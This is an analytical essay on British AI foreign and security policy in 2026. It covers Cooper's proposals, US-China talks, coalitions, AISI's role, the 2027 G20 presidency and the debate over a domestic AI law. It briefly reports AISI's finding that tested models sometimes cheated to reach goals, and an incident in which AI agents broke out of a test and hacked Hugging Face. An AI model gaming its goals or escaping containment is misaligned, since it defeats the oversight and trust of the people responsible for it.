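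The pessimists are probably right that the United States and China won't agree to a general limit on frontier AI in the next year or two. In the model's terms, the Trump administration seems to value winning too highly and fear disaster too little, and neither country can yet verify the other's compliance well enough to make up for that. But the talks of 2026 already show that rivals can agree on some things, and the pessimists' argument doesn't rule this out.

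Governments that fully accepted the pessimistic view would rely on national laws and better defences. These could protect hospitals and restrain companies at home, but they would leave nobody responsible for an accident that began in one country and did its damage in another. They would also do nothing to stop a race that the United States and China might both prefer to avoid.

### An agreement on shared dangers

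A more promising approach is to start with dangers that neither government expects to gain from, rather than with the race itself. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, considered a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. GCSP's article bases its case on self-preservation, arguing that the two countries need not like each other or share a worldview as long as both see the same threat.

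Biological terrorism is the clearest example. A terrorist's virus would spread across borders, so neither country would gain much by making AI models that help terrorists. Each would have reason to restrict such help even if the other did not, as in the model when the expected damage is very high. An agreement would then mainly help them coordinate measures both already want. The United States and China could compare tests for dangerous biological knowledge and warn each other when somebody found a way around an AI model's safeguards.

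Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a sequence of this kind to the Security Council in September. Governments would start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify each other's commitments, and then build a global system of alerts. The United States and China have begun with the alerts, which is sensible because a warning channel needs less trust than verification does. The proposed ban would add little by itself, since the 1972 convention already prohibits making biological weapons. It would be more useful if it required developers to test and protect their models.

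GCSP also supports a proposal by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, for a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk. Countries would agree on definitions of extreme risks, minimum safeguards and a collective response, without trying to regulate AI in general. The definitions would be the difficult part, because the United States might want them to cover Chinese open-weight models and China might want them to cover American military AI.

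The narrow approach would leave out much of what worried Cooper. Criminal hacking threatens both countries, but both governments also hack. Fraud and disinformation cause too little damage at any one time to count as extreme risks, and a state may be behind the disinformation. A narrow agreement also would not prevent AI from building its own successors, unless both governments came to fear losing control of AI as much as they fear an epidemic. Beijing might learn through the alert channel that an American company had lost control of a model, but the warning could come too late.

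The evidence supports a limited version of Cooper's premise. The United States and China have agreed on principles, and they might agree on a few technical standards during 2027, especially for testing models and reporting incidents. There is little sign that they would accept standards that restrained their strongest companies or their intelligence services.

### Beginning without them

Other countries could also agree among themselves and invite the United States and China to join later. Politico calls Burnham's plan a "coalition of the willing", and nine governments have already signed the Paris Declaration without either country. China has likewise founded an organisation without the United States.

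A coalition could write common tests, require companies to report incidents in its members' countries, and refuse to buy models that failed the tests. Its influence would depend on the size of its market. Developers might follow one set of rules everywhere if the EU, Japan, Canada and Britain all adopted it, but they could ignore Britain alone. The coalition would also have some influence over chip production if it included the Netherlands, where ASML is based. However, the Dutch government would take a great risk by using ASML against the United States, on which it depends for defence.

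The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines shows what such a group can achieve. The United States, China and Russia never joined, but more than 160 countries did, and the trade in these mines almost disappeared. After Russia invaded Ukraine, however, the three Baltic states, Finland and Poland decided to leave because they feared Russia, which the treaty did not bind. An AI coalition could also lose members if they came to believe that its rules were making them fall behind a rival outside it.

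Governments can also deal directly with American companies. Negotiators took about two months to agree the ten Dumfries House principles, according to LaCasse, and did not need a treaty with Washington. But the companies can change their minds, and the principles do not stop the American government from ordering them to do something else.

The main weakness of a coalition is that most frontier models come from the two countries outside it. Its members could control how people used those models at home and keep unsafe ones out, but they could not inspect a laboratory in California or Hangzhou without permission, or stop either country from using AI in its own cyberattacks. If a company kept its strongest model private and used it to build the next one, the coalition might not know the private model existed.

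## AI in British foreign and security policy

Cooper's essay was mainly about how Britain should manage with an America that does less for its allies. On AI, however, she needed Washington to do more, by accepting international rules that it had so far resisted. A coalition without the United States would fit most of her essay better than this position does.

### The essay's foreign policy

Cooper wrote that the world was more dangerous than it had been for decades, that many countries felt powerless to respond, and that their frustration was straining democracy. She argued that Europe had to prepare for a United States that was no longer the main guarantor of peace, whoever was in the White House. GMX quotes her as writing that "reduced dependence on any single ally will make us stronger."

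Cooper wanted European countries to do more of the work of NATO, the alliance through which the United States has helped defend Europe since 1949. She also wanted Britain to settle on "a closer but stable partnership" with the European Union, instead of haggling over one issue at a time, and to build alliances outside the big trading blocs.

This view of America was already common in Westminster. Chatham House's *Lord Robertson* (2026) describes an April report in which a House of Lords committee expected competition with China and public doubts about globalisation to shape future American governments of either party. Lord Robertson, the committee's chair and a former head of NATO, said Britain's heavy military dependence on the United States was "no longer tenable".

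AI is the hardest part of the essay to fit into this plan. European governments can respond to a less reliable America by buying more weapons and training more soldiers, but Europe has very few companies that can build a frontier model. A more European NATO might defend the Baltic states better, but it would not give European governments more influence over models trained in California.

The Next Web was only partly right that shared AI rules will be harder to agree if America is pulling back from the world. Cooper meant that the United States would do less to guarantee other countries' security, and a government that no longer wants that role may still sign a deal that protects its own citizens. Trump's talks with Xi on AI incidents are an example. But the United States and China can make such a deal by themselves, and they would have little reason to invite Britain.

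### AI in British policy before July 2026

Britain renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after refusing to sign the Paris summit statement. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. It also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, which Cooper then ran. The change committed the government to studying much the same threats she listed in July 2026, but gave the institute no power over developers.

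The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 treated AI mainly as something the armed forces needed more of. The government accepted all its recommendations and promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027, which would use software to connect sensors that find targets with weapons that hit them. It also promised to spend at least 10% of the military equipment budget on new technologies.

The National Security Strategy followed three weeks later. ADS's *National Security Strategy 2025* (2025) lists its three themes as security at home, strength abroad and sovereign capabilities. According to techUK's *National Security Strategy sets out new government spending commitments*, ministers planned to build national AI capacity, speed up AI adoption in important industries, and improve their understanding of its risks to national security. Only the third aim addressed the dangers of AI, and understanding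 them falls well short of asking other countries to limit them.

Cooper took up the subject as Foreign Secretary in December 2025, in a speech marking the centenary of the Locarno Treaties, which were meant to keep the peace in Europe after the First World War but failed to prevent the Second. The Record's *British government sanctions Russian and Chinese groups over information warfare* reports that she called for a "more agile form of multilateralism" against hybrid threats. She also announced sanctions on Rybar, a Russian media outlet with channels in 28 languages. According to The Independent, she accused it of using fake investigations and AI-driven content. She presented AI as another tool of an existing adversary, and Britain could impose the sanctions without agreement from Washington or Beijing.

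Cooper did not mention AI in her main foreign policy speech of the spring, *Foreign Secretary Mansion House address to City of London 2026* (Cooper, 2026), which she gave on 9 April. She spoke of "rapid technological change" that brought opportunities and vulnerabilities, but most of the speech was about the war between the United States, Israel and Iran. She repeated the government's promise to spend 5% of national income on national security by 2035, and said Britain should work through flexible groups of countries. She was warmer about America than in July, calling the alliance "deep and indispensable", though she defended Britain's decision to stay out of the first strikes on Iran.

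After Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, Cooper brought together more than 40 countries to demand that it reopen. Shortly afterwards, she said Britain would champion the consensus on free navigation that it had "helped build more than 100 years ago". In July she made the same argument in her essay on AI, with nuclear safety as the earlier consensus. The Hormuz meeting is not an encouraging precedent, because the strait was still closed when the essay appeared. The countries that came had agreed with one another, but reopening the strait depended on Iran changing its mind.

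Less than three months separated the speech from the essay. In that time AISI published its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the Five Eyes agencies warned of a change in cyberattacks, and Cooper visited China. Any of these could explain why Cooper, who in the speech had left AI as an unnamed part of "technological change", described it in the essay as possibly the greatest security challenge of the decade. That ranking and the comparison with Hiroshima were new in July. She also gave new prominence to rules for the technology itself, after a speech in December about punishing people who abused it. She had already pressed for international standards in China a month before the essay.

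### Dependence on American technology

British companies and officials rely heavily on frontier models from American companies, which train them mostly on American-designed chips. British intelligence relies on American agencies too. In *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy*, Maddox, O'Sullivan and Jenkins (2026) call military and intelligence ties with the United States indispensable for now, though they want Britain to become more independent.

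AISI's standing rests on early access to the strongest AI models, so the expertise that ministers offer other countries depends on decisions by American companies and, increasingly, the American government. The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's strongest models in June, and the temporary request that developers not share unreleased ones with Britain, showed how much control American officials have over that access. InternetUA described their hold over Mythos as a powerful lever over European allies.

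In *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) think it is unclear whether Britain will have access to the most powerful AI, and on what terms. They suggest acquiring leverage in the form of things that the United States and China want enough to trade for, such as new British chip companies, AI models for scientific research, and AISI's testing.

The government was already moving this way. In April 2026 the Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, launched a Sovereign AI Fund of about £500 million to invest in British companies. She launched it at Wayve, a London firm that makes software for self-driving cars. In *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI* (Kendall, 2026) she named Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis among Wayve's supporters. It is striking that a company she chose to represent British sovereignty in AI needs foreign carmakers, though they are useful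 customers and investors. The government has also promised a plan for AI hardware, according to Government Technology's *Tech secretary calls for greater control over AI to protect national security*.

£500 million is not enough for Britain to replace its American suppliers, which plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Britain is also short of cheap electricity. Cavanaugh and Singer report that some data centre projects face waits of fifteen years for a grid connection, and that industrial electricity costs three times as much as in America. In AI, less dependence on any single ally can therefore only mean having something to bargain with when that ally threatens to cut off supply.

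Working with Europe would help Britain a little. Maddox and colleagues see good prospects for cooperation with the EU on AI, research and rules for digital services. But even in defence, where both sides want to work together, talks on British access to a €150 billion EU fund collapsed in late 2025 over the entry fee and French demands about where equipment should come from. A shared European supply of frontier AI would cost far more and raise the same arguments about whose companies benefit.

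### China as a threat and a partner

In the Locarno speech, Cooper also sanctioned two companies based in China for what she called "vast and indiscriminate cyber activities" against Britain and its allies (Euronews, 2025). Less than two months later, Prime Minister Keir Starmer went to Beijing to repair relations, on the first visit by a British prime minister since 2018. CFR's *China in Europe January 2026* counts $2.2 billion in export deals and $2.3 billion in agreements on access to the Chinese market, in industries that included AI. *Starmer's China visit yields long list of positive outcomes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to resume their high-level security dialogue.

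Cooper followed on 2 June. She told Vice-President Han Zheng that Britain and China had a shared interest in "a rules-based international order". The Independent's *Cooper says UK and China have ‘shared interest’* (2026) reports that her officials carried disposable "burner" phones because of concern about Chinese spying.

After seeing Han and the foreign minister, Wang Yi, in Beijing, Cooper went to Shenzhen, the home of Huawei and Tencent, on the first visit to southern China by a British Foreign Secretary in 20 years. She toured a laboratory, where she saw uses of AI in healthcare and power grids. She told a business group that she had been discussing the need for stronger governance of AI, "including through the United Nations", as Birbeck reports in *Businesses welcome UK foreign secretary's south China visit* (2026) for the Chinese state website China.org.cn. Governance through the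 UN suits Beijing better than Washington, which might more readily accept the agreement between leading AI nations that she asked for in July.

Neither government announced an agreement on AI, and they described the talks differently. The UK government's *Foreign Secretary completes landmark trip to China and India* says that Cooper pushed for international standards and for cooperation on AI safety and security. It puts this in its account of Shenzhen, and lists Iran, Ukraine, Sudan and Ebola among the subjects in Beijing. *The 11th China-UK Strategic Dialogue Held in Beijing* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says that she offered to deepen cooperation on AI, trade, finance and energy, and does not mention safety. She probably went to discuss both the dangers of AI and business, though someone who read only one account could conclude that she had gone for just one of them.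 The one new partnership in the British account is a plan by the insurer Prudential and a British research centre to open healthy ageing hubs in China.

Liu, one of the people Cooper met, was more encouraging. Liu works on AI for robots at the Shenzhen institute whose laboratory Cooper toured. *China-UK cooperation vital in ensuring the AI era puts people first* (Liu, 2026) proposes that Britain contribute its strengths in science, law and governance, while China contributes manufacturing and scale. Cooper wanted Britain to play a similar role. But Liu doesn't speak for the Chinese government, and a researcher whose institute might gain British partners has reason to flatter them.

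Britain can sanction Chinese hackers and negotiate with the government that may have tolerated them without contradicting itself, just as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed the test ban while aiming missiles at each other. It is harder to decide what British officials could safely share. A detailed test of whether a model can break into a network also shows how to use it to do so, and American companies give AISI their models in confidence. If AISI told Chinese testers too much, those companies or their government might stop cooperating, so Britain's dependence on America limits what it can offer China.

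In June China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, asked Cooper for "reasonable" limits to what Britain counts as a security matter. He raised the subject again with her successor, Ed Miliband, in Manila on 23 July, three days after Miliband took office. People's Daily's *Chinese FM urges Britain to avoid imposing security implications* (2026) reports that he wanted fair treatment for Chinese companies and less talk of security in trade matters. Maddox and colleagues admit that British policy on China can look like a vague compromise, because any government has to balance trade, security and the need to talk to Beijing about problems such as AI. They would like ministers at least to tell businesses and universities more clearly where the limits are.

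#### Chinese models in Britain

Chinese open-weight models bring all these aims into conflict. In July the American government was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), named after a powerful Chinese model released that month, argues that Britain should not impose its own ban. A ban would hurt British start-ups that can't afford the largest American companies' fees. The article cites an estimate by the American investment firm A16Z that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. A ban would also make Britain more dependent on the United States, which is the opposite of what Cooper wanted.

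The strongest case for restricting these models is that criminals can remove their safeguards. Chatham House rightly responds that a model should be judged by what it can do, wherever it comes from. It also notes AISI's finding that every model the institute tested would sometimes cheat to reach a goal. A British ban could not keep the models from foreign hackers, who can download them elsewhere. Only an agreement that included China could stop a dangerous model from being published, which is a good argument for Cooper's talks in Beijing.

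### Investment and restraint

Kendall was promoting AI while Cooper was warning about it. In January, she called AI "the engine of economic power and of hard power" and said Britain was in "a race for the future" (*Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg*, 2026). At RUSI in April, she rejected calls to pause AI development as "a double betrayal" of British talent and interests, according to the official release, which Caithness Business reprinted as *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*.

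Cooper's essay came out ten weeks later. The two ministers did not strictly contradict each other, because Cooper never asked for a pause and Kendall also wanted to set standards with other "middle powers". But Kendall's standards covered how people deploy AI, while Burnham's concern in November was how companies build it. A government can easily tell investors that it wants safe AI in hospitals, but it is harder to tell them that Britain is racing for the future and also wants every developer to go no faster than people can control.

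Britain would give up less than the United States by restraining AI development. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its owner is American, and few other companies in Britain train frontier models. Britain might even profit from stricter rules. Cavanaugh and Singer say that an industry of more than 12,500 people has grown up around AISI to check AI systems, and compulsory testing would bring it more customers. This does not make the British proposals wrong, but American officials may reasonably notice that Britain is asking the United States to make most of the sacrifice.

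American retaliation is the main risk to investment. When Trump visited Britain in September 2025, the two governments announced a Technology Prosperity Deal to attract investment in technology and AI. Maddox and colleagues say the deal is now essentially frozen because the US government objects to Britain's tax on digital companies and its online safety rules. If those policies were enough to stall the deal, binding rules for AI developers could do more damage.

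Maddox and colleagues argue that British ministers should not keep quiet, because Starmer's government tried to avoid offending Trump and suffered retaliation anyway. They also advise ministers to court Congress, state governments and American companies. This is good advice on AI, since California already regulates frontier developers and some of those companies have asked for rules.

### What the Burnham government kept and changed

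Burnham kept most of the foreign policy set out in the essay. He gave Hamish Falconer, his chief negotiator with the EU, a seat at cabinet meetings. In August Falconer promised "a more ambitious relationship" with the EU. The larger change was in how Whitehall handles AI. Under Starmer, a junior minister was responsible for AI, and the Foreign Secretary and Technology Secretary described it differently. The AI minister now attends cabinet, and ministers from different departments can settle disagreements in the AI committee that Burnham chairs.

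The Prime Minister's Office gave that committee the task of unlocking the opportunities of AI "while managing it safely". The conflict between investment and restraint, previously fought between departments, is now handled in one committee chaired by the prime minister. That should at least produce a single British position for foreign governments to respond to, but it also makes the policy depend heavily on how long Burnham stays interested in it.

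The £500 million in the Budget comes on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The announcement did not give the split between AI testing, cyber defence and public services. The new money is small compared with other spending on security. Cooper promised 5% of national income for 2035, including 1.5% for resilience and wider security, which would be about £45 billion a year in an economy of today's size. Even if the government spent the whole £500 million in one year, it would be about 1% of that £45 billion. Maddox and colleagues add that neither Starmer nor Burnham has explained how to pay for the military part of the promise without higher taxes or cuts elsewhere, so AI will have to compete with ships and aircraft for money.

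Burnham also kept the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Starmer's government introduced in November 2025. It would toughen the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres and companies that run other firms' IT, and raise the fines for breaking them. Because the rules apply to the likely victims of an attack, they would make Britain safer even without an international agreement, and they would cover attacks by people as well as by AI.

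The bill does not cover government services, however, so it would not have applied to the Department for Work and Pensions, which attackers hit in November. Ministers have promised an amendment, but it commits them only to review whether those services should be covered. Meanwhile, Burnham has ordered a rapid review of every department's cyber defences, and a National Cyber Action Plan is due on 9 December.

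## Whether Britain can bring other countries to agreement

Cooper's sixth premise is that Britain can bring the United States, China and other leading AI nations together. Rival governments must trust the host country enough to attend and to let it chair the talks. The host should also have knowledge they lack, or they could just as well meet without it. It needs a specific occasion, because presidents rarely travel for a general discussion. It will also find it easier to get others to accept rules if it already follows some of its own.

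Britain has expertise, and in 2027 it will have an opportunity to seek agreement among other countries. Its weakness is that it has no law on frontier AI, which ministers, MPs and peers spent the autumn of 2026 arguing about.

### Trust in Washington and Beijing

The 2023 summit at Bletchley is Britain's best evidence that rival powers will come when it invites them. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, invited China and kept the invitation open when his predecessor, Liz Truss, publicly urged him to withdraw it. China sent a vice-minister of science and technology, the United States sent Vice-President Kamala Harris, and both countries supported the summit's declaration. RUSI praised Britain for getting them to the same meeting, but gave France equal credit for doing so in Paris fifteen months later.

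China could help to write the principles at Bletchley, but it had no part in the practical work. On the second day a smaller group of governments friendly to Britain met without Chinese officials and backed a plan to test new models before release.

China and the United States have both since had reasons to be wary of Britain. Britain has sanctioned Chinese companies for hacking, and it shares intelligence with the United States, so officials in Beijing may expect it to side with Washington. The Trump administration briefly asked American developers not to share unreleased models with Britain. A host doesn't have to be neutral. The United States brokered peace between Egypt and Israel in 1978 while it was Israel's main arms supplier. But President Carter could offer both countries billions of dollars in aid, and Britain has nothing comparable to give Trump or Xi.

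Britain's closeness to American companies could also raise doubts. On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about Matt Clifford, who had advised the prime minister on AI and helped to organise the Bletchley summit. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she said that Clifford had taken a global lobbying job at Anthropic and intended to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research, which she called a clear conflict of interest. A Chinese negotiator might wonder whether a British proposal on testing came from the government or from one of the companies it would apply to.

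Burnham has tried to make his proposal sound familiar in Washington. According to Byrne's transcript of the November hearing, Burnham pointed out that "guardrails" was President Trump's own word and said it would help if everyone was "talking the same language". This is sensible diplomacy, but Trump has used the word for something much weaker than Burnham wants.

### What AISI gives Britain to offer

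AISI tests frontier models and also runs the work behind the *International AI Safety Report*. According to Cavanaugh and Singer, it brought together more than 100 experts for the report, with an advisory panel nominated by more than thirty governments. A shared account of the evidence can save negotiators months of argument about facts, but it can't settle how much risk each country should accept.

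AISI has survived changes of government. Burnham told MPs it was "a global asset" and credited Sunak, a Conservative, with founding it. Foreign governments can therefore expect AISI to outlast the current prime minister, which they could not assume about most British AI policies.

But AISI depends on companies' goodwill. In its November report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. In such a disagreement, the company decides. This is a serious limitation for a country that wants to show others how independent checking works.

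AISI can download and test a Chinese open-weight model without asking anyone, but it needs an American company's permission to test an unreleased closed one. Chinese developers are unlikely to volunteer their unreleased models to a body that works closely with British intelligence. AISI could write good tests for other countries' institutes to run, but it would have much more trouble acting as a referee between the United States and China.

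### The 2027 presidency

Cooper's essay left open how Britain would get the leaders of both countries to come, and the G20 gives them a reason to. The country that holds the presidency sets the agenda and chairs officials' meetings throughout the year, so Britain can work on a text for months before the leaders see it. Britain can also invite non-members such as the Netherlands, which an agreement covering chips would need.

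By custom, each presidency works with the one before and the one after. In 2027 Britain would therefore work with the United States and South Korea, which hosted the 2024 summit where companies made their safety commitments. South Korea would be a useful partner in carrying out any compact after Britain's year ends. American officials would also be involved from the start, which could help win Trump's support or give them more chances to weaken the text.

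The committee's MPs want Britain to secure a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027, and have published a call for evidence on how to do it. "Convention" usually means a treaty, whereas Burnham's "compact" could be a statement with no legal force. A year is very little time to negotiate a treaty, particularly one that the American Senate would have to approve.

The presidency is also less valuable if the two most important countries don't need a host. Trump and Xi have already begun talks on AI without British help. Britain can still be useful by bringing the other G20 members into whatever the two leaders decide and by contributing AISI's tests.

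### Why Britain did not sign in Paris

Britain's own record is more mixed. In February 2025 it refused to sign the statement from the Paris AI summit. According to RUSI, the government said the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security.

Britain said it refused to sign the summit's statement because it wanted a stronger text. The criticism was fair, and RUSI considers the statement vague and free of firm commitments. But the refusal was awkward because China signed, and the only other prominent country to refuse was the United States, which wanted less regulation. Its vice-president, JD Vance, had told the summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety, and observers thought the Americans objected partly to language about diversity and inclusion. Britain's reasons were different, but other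 governments saw the two allies refuse together.

Britain's later behaviour supports its explanation. In November 2026 it signed the Paris Declaration, a more demanding text on testing frontier models, although the American government did not sign.

### The law that Britain has not passed

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. In the King's Speech that July, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, the government made a looser promise to seek "appropriate" legislation. Ministers at first expected to act within about a year, but by June 2025 they had delayed the bill by at least another year to prepare a broader one that also dealt with copyright.

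A year later there was still no bill. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, one peer complained that the government was legislating on cybersecurity but had "hesitated on a comparable approach to AI safety" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The peer compared AI with nuclear technology, as Cooper would a month later, and thought private ownership partly explained why governments were reluctant to regulate it. The peer also said that Britain feared damaging growth and the United States feared falling behind China.

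Burnham's arrival did not speed things up. At the end of July, Ball (2026) wrote in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that the new prime minister had scattered responsibility for technology across government. Narayan, for instance, works from both the Cabinet Office and the business department. In a September letter, Onwurah asked him whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face.

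By mid-September, MPs had heard rumours of a cabinet dispute. Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the business committee, wrote to Narayan on 16 September. Replying on 23 September, Narayan (2026) denied having sent cabinet colleagues a letter about AI regulation the week before, and said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". A foreign government would have learned very little about Britain's plans from this reply.

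Two weeks later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. Burnham had just promised his party conference a "new global code" for AI. At the same conference, Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the power supply and data centres to build one and its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

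Narayan's argument is weak. John Buyers, a lawyer at the law firm CMS whom Breese quotes, said that Narayan was overstating the law. The owners of unlicensed material can sue a developer who trains a model on it, but the developer is unlikely to have committed a crime and could avoid the problem by paying for licences. Copyright law also does little about training abroad. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because it accepted there was no evidence of training in Britain. Most of the models that worry ministers come from the United States and China. Other countries would also find it hard to copy a ban that Britain created by accident, if one exists at all.

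In the same month, the government was seeking much stronger powers through legislation. Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that ministers had added a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let them regulate AI companies anywhere in the world, with broad discretion to inspect the companies and test their systems. If Parliament passes the clause, Britain could turn some of AISI's voluntary access into a legal right. That right would be harder to enforce against a company with few staff or assets in Britain.

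### What MPs and peers want

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened a long-term inquiry on 13 October. According to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee first heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finished with AISI and government officials.

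In its report of 18 November, the committee identifies ten gaps in British rules. It wants legal access to models, independent checks, incident reports and a power to stop dangerous activity, and it wants ministers to define which harms and risks are acceptable. Developers would have to produce evidence of safety before release and contain the models they use only internally. Releases that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights, would need stronger safeguards. The committee also thinks victims need better ways to get compensation and whistleblowers need more protection.

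The MPs doubt that one law could do all this. They suggest combining targeted regulation with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for people who misuse models, and an international convention. This is far more than the government has accepted. Britain could do much of this work at home while it waits for the G20.

Other parliamentarians have different priorities. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called on 14 September for a new AI law and a single regulator with enforcement powers. Its chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, wants people to know when AI is used in decisions about them, and to be able to challenge mistakes. Sobel has also proposed a ban on superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported on 15 September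 that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Burnham to support the ban. The government said this was not the right approach.

A milder campaign has more supporters. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reported on 30 July that more than 125 lawmakers wanted the government to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the House of Lords, leads the campaign with the group ControlAI. That is a large number of lawmakers for a technical subject, but less than a tenth of the two houses. Formal recognition would commit ministers to taking the danger seriously but would not oblige any company to act.

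Berger also wants heavy investment in British AI, because the country relies completely on American and Chinese models. These aims may be compatible, since a country with its own developers would have more to offer in a negotiation, though it would also have more to lose from strict limits.

#### The government's position in December

Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, gave the government's response on 6 December. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He also warned that such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

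Reynolds is right that Britain can't make the world safe by itself. His point about access also has some merit. Britain has about 69 million people, compared with roughly 450 million in the EU, so a company that disliked British rules could launch there late or not at all without losing much business. This is a reason to want an international agreement, because companies could not avoid rules that applied in every large market.

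Reynolds's argument is weaker as a reason for having no law. Companies that sell frontier models in the EU must already test them and report serious incidents, and they still sell there. If Britain copied those duties, compliance would cost the same companies little extra. Washington might still object, but Reynolds's concern would then be American retaliation rather than a practical obstacle to legislation.

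The dispute is largely within the governing party. Byrne, Onwurah and Sobel, the three MPs whose committees have pressed ministers hardest, are all Labour. Two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats sit on Byrne's committee, which suggests its ideas have some appeal in other parties, though backbenchers can't commit their party leaders.

### British public opinion

Voters seem to want more regulation than ministers have offered. In late 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research organisations, surveyed 3,513 people. Of these, 72% said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. And 88% said it was important for government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm.

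YouGov polled 2,344 adults for ControlAI in January 2025, and 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, while 60% supported a ban on developing AI smarter than humans. The support for a ban is more informative, because it is easy to agree that a product should be safe. A campaign group paid for the poll, and people might answer differently if a question mentioned Reynolds' warning that Britain could lose access to new models. Both surveys also predate the escapes and resignations of 2026.

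These results make it less likely that a future government would win votes by abandoning international rules. This matters because other countries won't want to make concessions for a British policy that could be dropped at the next election.

### Singapore, France and the value of rules at home

A country without binding rules of its own can help others agree on a voluntary text. It is less clear whether such a country can persuade them to accept binding rules, and the experience of other hosts suggests that this depends on what it asks for.

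Singapore has six million people, but its ambassador to the UN, Burhan Gafoor, chaired talks on cybersecurity among all the UN's members from 2021 to 2025. Russia invaded Ukraine a few months after the talks began, and any country could block the outcome. Gafoor aimed for small results along the way. One was a directory of officials whom governments could contact in a cyber emergency. In July 2025 all the members, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on a final report and a permanent UN forum to continue the work. RUSI says Singapore earlier acted as a bridge between Western and Eastern powers on cybersecurity, and suggests that such countries could do the same for AI.

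France failed to bring the countries at the Paris summit to agreement, although it is much larger and richer than Singapore and both the United States and China attended. It had widened the agenda from safety to include innovation and investment. The United States reportedly insisted that the statement leave out existential risk, environmental damage and the UN, but then refused to sign it.

Singapore succeeded with a narrow subject, years of preparation and modest requests. It also acted as a mediator and did not ask the great powers to adopt Singapore's own policy. Domestic law doesn't explain why Singapore did better than France. France was already subject to the EU's AI Act, but this did not help it with Washington, because Vance used the summit to attack burdensome regulation.

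Britain wants to be both a mediator and an advocate. Burnham has written the four guardrails and wants other countries to accept them, so those countries can reasonably ask whether Britain has accepted them itself. China could point out that its companies must already assess and register their models before offering them to the public, which British law does not require.

Britain was in a stronger position when it hosted the UN climate conference in Glasgow in 2021, because two years earlier it had made its own target of net zero emissions by 2050 legally binding. Nearly 200 countries agreed to a pact, the first from these conferences to call for less use of coal. But Britain's example wasn't enough to make India or China give up coal they thought they needed, and India, with China's support, weakened the wording on coal at the last moment. Britain's credibility had also suffered because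 ministers were considering a new coal mine in Cumbria.

Even a short law on AI would remove an easy objection, that Britain is asking other countries to adopt rules it hasn't tried itself. Ministers could use a bill already before Parliament to make frontier developers report serious incidents to the government within a fixed time. Britain could then ask the other members to adopt the same rule at its own summit in November 2027.
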